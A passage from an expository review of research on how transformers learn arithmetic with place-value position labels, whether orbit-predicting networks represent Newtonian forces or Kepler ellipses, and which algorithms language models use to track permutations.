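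Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. This doesn't solve the problem, because the distance between matching digits grows with the length of the numbers. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on numbers with up to eight digits. Those with RoPE learned a shortcut tied to the training lengths and did worse on longer numbers than those without any position encoding.

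Labels based on distance can cause problems even at the length used in training. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained to add four numbers with two such schemes learned the higher digits but still had not learned the units digit after more than two million training steps.

### Giving matching digits the same label

Two teams independently proposed labelling digits by place value. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) called their labels Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) named their method after how it ties positions together.

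In both methods, the network writes the answer backwards, because it writes one digit at a time and carries move from the units to the higher places. McLeish and colleagues also reverse the inputs, so the example becomes 356 + 94 = 207. Cho and colleagues reverse only the answer and pad the numbers with zeros, which gives 653 + 049 = 2070. The table compares the labels with ordinary positions for the sum written in its usual order.

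| Place | Digits in 653, 49 and 702 | Ordinary positions | Abacus label | Coupled label, starting at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 9, 2 | 3, 6, 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Tens | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 5, 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6, none, 7 | 1, none, 8 | 3 | 6 |

Each label again stands for a learned vector. If training used numbers of up to 20 digits and the labels always began at 1, the network would never learn a useful vector for label 50. McLeish and colleagues therefore drew a random starting label between 1 and 100 for each batch of training examples. All numbers in the batch shared it, so matching digits still had the same label. A 20-digit number could then have labels as high as 119. In testing, the labels started at 1, so the range of starting labels used in training limits the length of the numbers the network can handle.

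### Training and test lengths

McLeish and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, using a single graphics processor for one day. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Their best networks scored 99.1 per cent on sums that included longer numbers than any in training, up to 100 digits. In another test, five networks scored at least 95 per cent on numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. According to the paper, the previous record was 2.5 times that length.

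Cho and colleagues used a transformer with only one layer. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, its median accuracy over eight runs stayed above 95 per cent up to 200 digits, the longest they tested in that experiment. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and up to 20 digits for 135-digit sums. In a larger experiment, training on up to 160 digits gave strong results at 500 digits.

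These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team reported the version of the network from each run that had the lowest error on separate 200-digit sums. The network never trained on such sums.

### Separating the labels from other changes

McLeish and colleagues also changed the architecture by adding input injection, which feeds the original embeddings into every layer, and looping, which applies the same layers several times. An ordinary 16-layer transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9 per cent on the longer sums, and these changes raised the score to 99.1. The ordinary transformer did much worse without position labels or with FIRE, a learned scheme based on distances that had previously worked best for addition. Looping improved the results with these alternatives too, so its benefit doesn't depend on Abacus embeddings.

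A transformer can also learn to add longer numbers without place labels. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists in a comparison a looped transformer that does this with no position encoding. It succeeds only if the number of loops matches a predetermined number of steps, so someone still has to supply part of the solution.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the random starting label alone could explain their result. They gave transformers ordinary positions with a random start, which also trains the vectors for high positions but doesn't mark matching digits. These transformers failed on longer sums. An older method, index hints, did better in the team's tests, working up to about 50 digits and failing completely from 70. It writes a letter before each digit to mark its place, as in a6b5c3. This gives the network similar information, but the network has to connect each letter to its digit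 and write the letters in its answer.

To test digit matching on its own, McLeish and colleagues used a task without carries. The network received two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a single 1, and had to write a string as long as the longer input with the 1 in the same place. Abacus embeddings helped on longer strings in all three architectures they tried. Most of the remaining errors were answers with one zero too many or too few.

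In their sorting experiments, Abacus embeddings outperformed FIRE on longer numbers but not on longer lists. The networks were trained on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers were longer than in training, Abacus scored 68.6 per cent and FIRE 55.3 per cent. When the lists were longer, Abacus scored 9.7 per cent and FIRE 21.4 per cent. Abacus embeddings mark a digit's place within its number, so they don't directly help a network keep track of many numbers.

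### Why one layer can be enough

Cho and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add very long numbers if it has coupled positions. An attention head is a part of the layer that collects information from selected tokens. The proof constructs the weights explicitly. For embeddings with d values, where d is at least 21, the construction works for numbers of up to this many digits:

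2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

The brackets mean rounding down. Adding two values to each embedding doubles the maximum length, much as an extra binary digit doubles how many numbers one can write. With d = 57, the limit is more than a million digits.

The two heads divide the work. Suppose the network is adding 653 and 049 and has written 2 and 0, the units and tens of the answer. It now needs the hundreds digit:

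1. The first head collects the two hundreds digits, 6 and 0, which add up to 6.
2. The second head collects the three tens digits: 5 and 4 from the inputs and 0 from the answer. Since 5 + 4 is 9, the 0 in the answer means that a carry arrived from the units and made the total 10. The tens therefore pass on a carry as well.
3. The rest of the layer adds this carry to 6 and gets 7.

The last digit the network wrote shows whether a carry arrived, so the network never has to trace one back through several places. Each new digit depends on at most five earlier ones, however long the numbers are.

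Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation of this kind in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They prove that, in an idealised model of attention, length generalisation is possible if each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens that lie close together. The relevant digits in a long sum are far apart in the text, but shared position labels make them close in the positions the network uses.

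Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer without position information cannot learn addition. Such a network gives the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. It must therefore begin its answers to 653 + 49 and 356 + 49 with the same digit, although the correct units digits are 2 and 5. Its best possible accuracy is 6.2 per cent for three-digit numbers and 0.13 per cent for five-digit numbers.

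This impossibility result is narrower than the positive one. It doesn't cover one-layer transformers with ordinary position labels or deeper transformers, which can recover some of the order because each token receives information only from earlier tokens.

### Longer numbers as evidence about the algorithm

Longer sums are a harder test than modular addition, where the unseen pairs come from the same finite table as the training pairs. A network that adds 200-digit numbers after training on 30 digits cannot have memorised the answers or learned a separate procedure for each length.

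Many different procedures could still pass. Golowich and colleagues point out that success on short inputs alone can never guarantee success on long ones, because a learned function that differs from the correct one on any long input will fail on some set of long inputs. A network can make such errors and still score highly on random long sums. Suppose a network could not pass a carry through five or more consecutive places where the digits add up to 9. In a random sum, the digits in a given place have a 10 per cent chance of adding up to 9, so this network would get fewer than one in 2,000 random 100-digit sums wrong. It would, however, fail on sums such as 999,999 + 1.

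Attention patterns give more direct evidence about the algorithm. Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head transformer on numbers of up to five digits, then averaged its attention patterns over 10,000 sums of six-digit numbers. One head attended mainly to the two digits in the place the network was about to write, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry. This closely matches the construction in the proof, although the team did not derive the trained weights from it. The patterns show where the network gets information but not how it uses it, so they support the proposed algorithm without establishing every step.

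The labels also don't force a network to use this algorithm. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, six-layer transformers did slightly worse on long numbers than shallower ones. The researchers suspect that the larger networks learned shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. One-layer networks needed both the zeros and the reversed answer to generalise almost perfectly, while six-layer networks did slightly better without them.

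### Adding many numbers

With more than two numbers, matching digits by place is no longer enough. The units digit of the answer depends on the units digits of all the numbers, so the network has to combine more digits as the list grows. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, solved this by training the network to write down running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, it writes 0, 57, 105 and 201, each filled up with zeros and reversed:

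057 + 048 + 096 = 000 > 750 > 501 > 102

Each step now adds just two numbers, the running total and the next number in the list. Each digit has two labels. One marks its place value, and the other links each number in the list to the running total that the network adds it to, so 048 shares a label with 750.

The team trained transformers to add lists of up to ten numbers, each with up to ten digits, and tested them on lists of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Two-layer networks reached a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent for every combination of list length and number length. The hardest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90 per cent accuracy on them implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 tokens.

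The networks needed both written steps and labels. Without written steps, they scored close to zero outside the training range, even with place labels. With written steps but no shared labels, they failed to add 13 numbers of 13 digits each. The method also worked for multiplication, with a longer set of written steps and three labels per token. Networks trained on numbers of up to ten digits multiplied 20-digit by 15-digit numbers with a median accuracy of about 79 per cent.

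The researchers supplied much more than a representation here. The training examples contain the running totals, so they teach the network the order of the steps as well as the answer. The network's success shows that a transformer can learn to carry out this procedure on longer inputs, but it gives little evidence of whether the network would have learned the procedure from the answers alone.

### Labels in general-purpose models

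The 2024 networks learned only a few arithmetic and similar tasks. McLeish and colleagues combined Abacus embeddings with RoPE and with FIRE, and both combinations improved addition on longer numbers, but they did not test any of these networks on ordinary language. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that standard number representations still don't mark place value explicitly.

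Adding such features to a finished language model seems difficult. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on number tasks, many of its scores improved considerably. Also changing its position encoding, tokenizer or number format made the results worse, probably because the existing layers had adapted to the old inputs. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) concludes that methods such as Abacus are often unusable in pretrained models. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not include Abacus in their comparison of position encodings, and neither paper tests a language model pretrained with Abacus labels.

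Pretrained models can also learn to process digit positions separately without special labels. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found this in four models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Three of the four encode several digits as one token, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the separation.

Models still struggle with longer numbers when they answer directly. Ni tested Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of number tasks and formats. With minimal reasoning, the model got 92.5 per cent right on shorter numbers and 63.4 per cent on longer ones. Extended reasoning raised the score on longer numbers to 85.0 per cent but lowered it on shorter ones to 86.4 per cent. Written reasoning can thus partly make up for the missing structure, but in this test it used about 21 times as many tokens.

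Some researchers have tried to avoid designing labels for each task by making position information adapt to the text. In *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let each layer update a token's position vector according to the content around it. The method improved language modelling on long texts, including in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, but it improved addition much less than place labels had. After training on up to 40 digits, networks using it averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy on a grid of lengths up to 80, compared with 27.0 per cent for FIRE and 26.3 per cent for RoPE. A network that was always right at the trained lengths and always wrong beyond them would score about 25 per cent.

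Place labels work so well because their designers already knew how addition works. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to tasks with a known structure. Golowich and colleagues relax this requirement by training a transformer to predict the labels itself, which extends the method to tasks where the right labels depend on the input. Researchers still need the correct labels for the training examples.

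## Planetary orbits learned as curves or as forces

Place labels supply part of the one method their designers had in mind, but two well-known methods give the same predictions for a planet's motion around a star. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move along ellipses, so one can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun, so one can also calculate the force at the planet's current position and work out how it bends the path. A network that predicts orbits well could be using either method, or neither.

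### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network was given the recorded positions in order and learned to predict the next one. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

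The team wanted to know whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the state of the bodies (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines how they will move. A network that has learned to represent orbits by their state should also use the state when it learns a new task about the same orbits.

The researchers tested this with what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, this one isn't a classifier fitted to a network's activations. It works as follows:

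1. Choose a random weighted sum of the quantities in the state, and calculate it for 100 examples. Repeat this with other weights to get 100 small datasets.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on each dataset, which gives 100 different networks.
3. Give all 100 networks the same new inputs, and measure how similar their predictions are for each pair of inputs.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of a list of past positions.
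5. Check whether the transformer treats the same pairs of inputs as similar as the oracle does.

For two inputs x and x′, the similarity in step 3 is:

similarity(x, x′) = − average over all datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

Here m_D is the network fine-tuned on dataset D. The similarity is zero if every network gives both inputs the same answer, and negative otherwise. If two recordings have different histories but end in the same state, any weighted sum of the state is the same for both, so the oracle always gives them the same answer. A transformer that relied on the state would too. The actual transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

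### Five laws of gravity

The team also tested the network on force itself, which follows from the state by Newton's law:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions. It predicted the force at the other positions poorly.

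They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that reproduces the predictions. For five random samples, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the team replaced the transformer with a simple model that looked up the most similar known states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

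The formulas probably mean little, because the search could combine sines, cosines and exponentials and would return some such expression even for predictions that follow no simple law. The planet's mass also complicates the result, because it affects the force but hardly affects the orbit, so the network can barely infer it from the positions. This cannot explain the failure on our solar system, because the team had scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1 in that test. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed to produce Newton's law.

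Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had made the force easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true values. Its deeper layers had changed considerably and lost information about the planets' speed and distance from the star.

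Internò and colleagues attribute this loss to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That objection applies to the test on our solar system, but the larger test by Vafa and colleagues included stars of many masses. The two results are also compatible, because a network may contain information about forces without using it to learn a new task, and the inductive bias probe measures whether the network uses it.

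Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The networks had learned the distinctions that their training task required. This suggests that networks trained on orbits also learn what their task requires, and predicting a planet's next position may not require forces.

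### Coordinates as 7,000 unrelated tokens

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in how the transformer received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins about 0.014 units wide. Each bin had its own token, and the token embeddings started out random, so two neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. As with arbitrary symbols for numbers, the network had to learn the order from the training data.

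Liu and colleagues measured how well the model had done so by looking for a direction in the embeddings that matched each true coordinate. The match had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes, meaning that it explained about 86% of the variation in each coordinate. Because the coordinates span such a wide range, this still implies a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. On this map, a circular orbit broke up into four clusters, one for each quarter of the circle, with little order inside them.

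The team then trained small transformers on sine waves to find out when a better map forms. For V bins and D training tokens, the results closely followed this formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share of variance by about 2.5, because each bin then appears less often in training. Doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. With 6,400 training tokens, the formula gives an R² of 0.99 for 128 bins and 0.78 for 1,024 bins. Longer embeddings helped only up to about eight values.

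The formula does not extend to large networks. For 7,000 bins and the 20 billion tokens that Vafa and colleagues used, it predicts an almost perfect map. In larger experiments with up to 100 million tokens, Liu and colleagues found that additional data helped less and less, while reducing the number of bins to 128 still greatly improved the map. But fewer bins make the positions less precise, so an intermediate number of bins is best for prediction.

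Tokens seem to make the physics harder to learn, but not impossible. *From Kepler to Newton* makes a stronger claim in its conference abstract, that spatial smoothness (nearby positions having similar representations) is required for learning any physical model, but the evidence doesn't support this. The original transformer predicted positions far more precisely than its embedding map would allow, so it must have recovered the finer detail in its later layers or in a form that a linear probe misses. Internò and colleagues also found that the force became easier to read in deeper layers.

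*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports that adding a component that represents the geometry between pairs of bodies improved a transformer's forecasts of planetary motion, even though the model still predicted tokens. Better forecasts alone don't show which method the model used.

### Why plain coordinates need noise

The simplest way to preserve nearness is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers and have it predict the next two numbers directly, so it has no map to learn. But Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better.

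Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to accumulating errors. To predict 50 steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs. A small error puts the planet slightly off its orbit, and the network then has to continue from a history unlike any in its training data. Tokens limit these errors because every prediction has to fall into one of a fixed set of bins. Networks that predicted plain numbers had no such limit, and their simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space.

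The remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

loss = Σ |r_(i+1) − f(r_i + σε_i, …, r_0 + σε_0)|²

Here r_i is the planet's position at step i, f is the network, ε_i is random noise and σ sets its size. The network learns to find the right orbit from a slightly wrong history. Predictions were best at σ = 0.1, for orbits whose semi-major axis (half the longest diameter of the ellipse) was between 0.5 and 2. With much more noise, the network could no longer learn the orbits well.

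With the best noise level for plain coordinates and the best number of bins for tokens, plain coordinates gave more accurate predictions than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, plain coordinates did worse than tokens on large training sets, which may explain the earlier result.

### Two positions or a hundred

Plain coordinates suit Kepler's method and Newton's equally well. Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of past positions given to the network, to influence which method it would learn.

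Newton's method needs only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately:

r(next) ≈ 2 · r(now) − r(previous) − GM · r(now) / |r(now)|³ · Δt²

M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. The team's simulations used GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The star's pull shifts it by 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

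Kepler's method requires the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse. A network given 100 past positions can estimate these well, because 100 positions cover one to nine full orbits in this dataset.

The researchers used linear probes to look for the quantities in Newton's method, which are the strength of the force and its two components. They also probed for those in Kepler's method, which are the two axes of the ellipse and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points towards the planet's closest approach to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits. The table gives the approximate R² for each quantity in the layer where it was easiest to read.

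| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The unexplained share of the force was about 100 times larger with the long context than with the short one, although the scores look close together. At context lengths in between, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse easier to read as the context grew.

The networks with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that the ellipse method is more robust to noise. If two positions recorded 0.2 time units apart each contain noise of 0.1, the velocity calculated from them is typically off by about 0.7 along each axis, compared with a speed of 1 for the planet in the example above. Fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out much of this noise. A researcher who chose the context length by accuracy alone would therefore pick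 the network that represents the ellipse better than the force.

In this experiment, plain coordinates made the quantities for both methods easy to learn, and the context length determined which method's quantities the network represented more precisely. The input representation therefore did not determine the choice between methods. Similarly, the Clock and the Pizza both represent numbers on circles, and the type of attention influences which one a network learns.

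A short context doesn't make Kepler's method impossible. A planet's position and speed v already determine the size of its ellipse:

semi-major axis = 1 / (2/|r| − v²/GM)

Two positions are enough to estimate both, which may be why the ellipse was still fairly easy to read with the short context. Conversely, the force in these simulations depends only on the current position, which the network with the long context also receives.

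### How much physics the short context supplies

Liu and colleagues describe their interventions as general assumptions that require little knowledge of the law the model should learn. But they chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. Two positions are also enough only because every star in their dataset has the same mass. A network can calculate a planet's velocity from two positions, but not how quickly that velocity is changing, so it cannot infer the star's mass. The stars in the simulations of Vafa and colleagues had between 0.5 and 5 times the mass of the sun. A network with only two positions could not predict those orbits reliably, even if it used Newton's law.

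The team speculates that a network using forces would predict better in situations unlike its training data. That may be true for new orbits around the same star, but a network that had learned GM = 1 as a constant would make wrong predictions for orbits around a heavier star.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu advises against strict limits on context because tasks such as video generation also require consistency over long periods. Liu suggests restricting only some attention heads to recent inputs, or training on more varied systems. Ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion, but Newton's laws still apply to it, so training on varied systems might favour learning forces without any limit on context.

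The post also suggests that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's method. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from different networks, which were trained on plain coordinates and only one star mass. The original transformer may instead have learned a collection of rules that each work for some orbits, as Vafa and colleagues believe.

### Whether the network computes with the force

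A probe score of 0.999 shows that the force is easy to read from the activations, but the network may not use it to predict the next position. With GM fixed, the force follows directly from the planet's position, so a network could represent it as a by-product of processing the coordinates. In another transformer, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) found that probes could read the intermediate results of a plausible algorithm, but these were not the main quantities the network passed on to produce its output. Some quantities were easy to read even before training.

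Comparing the two context lengths is more informative than either score alone. If the probes only detected what any network would represent about a position, they should have read the force about equally well in both cases. But a network with a short context has less other information to represent, which could make the force easier to read even if the network never uses it.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had earlier proposed stricter criteria for a simpler system, an oscillating spring. They asked whether a probe can recover a method's intermediate results from a network, and whether networks that represent these results better also predict better. They added two causal criteria and concluded that their transformers used the matrix exponential method, a known numerical technique.

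The orbit experiments meet the first of these criteria for both the force and the ellipse. A causal test would change the force represented in the activations and measure the effect on the prediction. In the example above, doubling the force should move the predicted position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.940, 0.199). A shift of that size would be good evidence that the network uses the force to compute its prediction.

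## Practice tasks that decide how a model tracks permutations

In the orbit experiments, the limit on past positions applied throughout training. A practice task ends before the main task begins, so it can affect the result only through what the network has already learned. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that such a task can determine which of two algorithms a language model uses to follow a series of rearrangements. They also altered the activations of trained models to see which information the models relied on, which the orbit experiments did not do.

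### Following a series of swaps

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC and someone moves them four times:

| Step | Move | Order afterwards | Parity of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap positions 1 and 2 | BAC | Odd |
| 2 | Swap positions 2 and 3 | BCA | Odd |
| 3 | Move the last cup to the front | ABC | Even |
| 4 | Swap positions 1 and 3 | CBA | Odd |

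Parity depends on the number of swaps, as in the experiments of Jeong and colleagues. Step 3 takes two swaps, so it is even. The other three moves are odd, so the whole series is odd, and CBA is indeed one swap away from ABC. Three of the six possible orders are odd (BAC, ACB and CBA), so parity rules out half of them.

Parity is easy to compute because it only requires counting the odd moves. The final order is harder because the sequence of moves matters. Steps 1 and 2 turn ABC into BCA, but in the opposite order they would give CAB.

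Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, with one token for each permutation, and trained models to give the current order after every step. They did this for three objects and for five. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. They chose permutations because many other problems that involve tracking a changing situation, such as evaluating logical expressions, can be converted into permutations of five objects.

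### Two algorithms

A model that applied one move per layer could follow only about 12 moves with 12 layers. The associative algorithm gets further by combining neighbouring moves first. For the four moves above, it works as follows:

1. One layer combines steps 1 and 2 into a single permutation, which moves the first cup to the end. The same layer combines steps 3 and 4, which together swap positions 1 and 2.
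2. The next layer combines these two results. Moving the first cup to the end turns ABC into BCA, and swapping positions 1 and 2 gives CBA.

The model's intermediate results describe what a stretch of moves does to any starting order, so the model doesn't need the order after step 3 to get the final answer. Each layer doubles the length of the stretches, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

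The parity-associative algorithm first uses the early layers to count the odd moves, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA in the example. It then works out the remaining information in stages, much like the associative algorithm. In models trained on three objects, Li and colleagues found that this remaining information sorted the six orders into three pairs, each with one odd and one even order. For example, a model that paired the orders by their last cup would find that A is last, which leaves BCA and CBA, and only CBA is odd. The pairs differed from model to model.

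### What each algorithm should look like inside

Before examining the trained models, Li and colleagues predicted the results of two tests for each of four candidate algorithms. The first test, activation patching, used two sequences that differed only in the first move. They ran the model on one sequence, but replaced its activations in a chosen layer, from the start up to a chosen position, with those from the other sequence. They then measured how far the answer shifted towards the other sequence's answer. For the second test, they trained linear probes to read the current order and its parity from each layer.

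| Algorithm | How much of the sequence to replace to change the answer | Where probes can read the order | Where probes can read parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | One more position with each layer | One more move with each layer | With the order, or nowhere |
| All moves at once (three objects only) | Only the start in early layers, everything after that | All lengths after a fixed number of layers | All lengths after a fixed number of layers |
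| Associative | About twice as much with each layer | Twice the length with each layer | With the order, or nowhere |
| Parity-associative | Twice as much with each layer for a partial change, everything for a full one | Twice the length with each layer | All lengths after a few layers |

The trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative predictions and the other matching the parity-associative predictions. For each model, patching and probing always indicated the same group. The researchers found no evidence of the other two algorithms.

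In the parity group, the effect of patching depended on whether the two sequences' answers had the same parity. If they did, the results looked like those of an associative model. If not, replacing part of the sequence in the middle layers moved the model towards the other answer but left it with the wrong parity, because the model had already computed parity in earlier layers. Around the second layer, a probe gave the correct order of three objects a probability of about one third, as expected from parity alone.

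These models also had attention heads that concentrated on odd moves. For three objects, the clearest such head in a parity-associative model attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones at 90.1 per cent of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure in an associative model was 3.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues point out that these signs are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the algorithm. The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm is particularly unclear. They don't specify how models combine the remaining information, and they suspect that models partly memorise it.

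That may explain why the parity group did worse on long sequences. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length of 100 moves and got worse quickly beyond it, but the associative models generally stayed accurate for longer. They also learned faster. In the parity group, the parity of the answers stayed correct well past the length at which the exact order started to go wrong, so the second stage must have failed first.

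### How much the outcome varied

Models with the same design and starting weights could learn different algorithms if they saw the training data in a different order. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, using up to 12 data orders. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one otherwise. Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

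### Choosing the algorithm with a practice task

The differences between Pythia models suggest that earlier training can influence which algorithm a model learns. To test this directly, the researchers trained models on an intermediate task before training them to track three objects.

One task was designed to teach parity: the model read a sequence of permutations and had to output 1 if combining them gave an odd permutation and 0 if it gave an even one. Another task used artificial documents of 100 symbols, each standing for one of the six permutations. Every document mixed four "topics" that made different symbols more likely, and the model had to predict the next symbol, which doesn't require combining any permutations. As a control, other models practised on documents in which all six symbols were equally likely at every position.

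The table also includes two procedures from the paper's appendix. One added a loss that rewarded an early layer for encoding parity, and the other started with short sequences and moved on to longer ones.

| Preparation | Models | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2 | About half each |
| None | Pythia, pretrained on text | Mostly associative |
| None | Pythia, from random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
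| Predicting parity | GPT-2 and Pythia, from random weights | Parity-associative |
| Predicting parity | Pythia, pretrained on text | Consistently parity-associative |
| Documents with topics | GPT-2 and Pythia, from random weights | Always associative |
| Random documents | Control | Same proportions as without preparation |
| Extra parity loss | An early layer, such as the third | Consistently parity-associative |
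| Short sequences first | GPT-2, five runs | Associative in 2, parity-associative in 3 |

The pretrained Pythia models provide the most convincing case, because parity practice reversed their usual tendency to learn one algorithm over the other. The extra loss supports the same explanation, since it specified the feature and the layer that should contain it, and the models then used the algorithm that relies on that feature. Howe's early use of a structural prior changed how soon networks generalised, whereas teaching a feature early changed which algorithm these models learned.

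One version of the extra loss also required the early layer to encode the current move. Models trained with this version usually generalised better than those trained to encode only parity, presumably because the later layers still need the individual moves to work out the rest of the answer.

It is less clear why documents with topics favoured the associative algorithm. The share of odd permutations doesn't seem to be the reason. According to the paper's frequencies, about 89 per cent of the symbols were odd on average in one set of documents and about 41 per cent in another, yet both led to the associative algorithm. The random documents show that seeing the symbols beforehand isn't enough. But those documents contained no pattern to learn, so we can't tell from them whether the topics mattered or any learnable prediction task would have had the same effect.

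Starting with short sequences had no obvious effect on which algorithm the models learned, although the researchers had expected it to favour the associative algorithm because parity is less useful for short sequences. Five runs are too few to rule out a modest influence. The procedure may have failed to steer the models because it changed only the order of difficulty and taught no particular feature. After training on sequences of 25 moves, all five models handled that length well, but only those that learned the associative algorithm could already handle the next stage, 50 moves.

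For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified models after 10,000 training steps by how their accuracy changed with sequence length, without waiting for the full patching and probing results. They had found that this early pattern predicted the eventual algorithm. So the steering results rest on a less direct measure than the original discovery of the two groups. The two algorithms also have much in common, since both combine stretches of moves in stages. The practice tasks changed whether a model first computed parity separately.

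In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Li explains that models build heuristics from early in training into their later mechanisms, and suggests that future training methods could discourage such habits. Parity is an unusual heuristic because it is always correct, though it only partly determines the permutation. It seems to have done harm only because the models built a less reliable second stage around it.

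### Permutations in ordinary language

Li and colleagues also expressed the task in English, with instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." Here, a pretrained Pythia model showed signs of the parity-associative algorithm, while one trained from random weights seemed to use the associative algorithm. With symbols, the pattern was usually the reverse. The difference may be chance, because the paper shows only one model of each kind, but it is a reason to doubt that a preference found in one format will hold in another.

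General language models may use neither algorithm. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined how they follow objects through several changes described in natural language. The models collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating a representation of the situation from token to token or from layer to layer.

The training format matters too. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct order after every move, which ordinary text rarely provides. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* converted permutations into records of running code that show the state only occasionally, and trained models to predict the next token. Transformers failed on this task, while some recurrent networks succeeded.

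### When easier examples make a solution reachable

GPT-2 learned both tracking algorithms without any practice task, so practice only had to change how likely it was to learn each one. On some other tasks, a network never finds a solution unless it also trains on easier examples.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied a task in which a network follows one of N objects through a chain of permutations. Half of the permutations appear in the input. The other half are hidden but stay the same in every example, so the network has to learn them from the training data. The paper compares this to being told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then working out which day John plays by remembering that quarterback is a football position.

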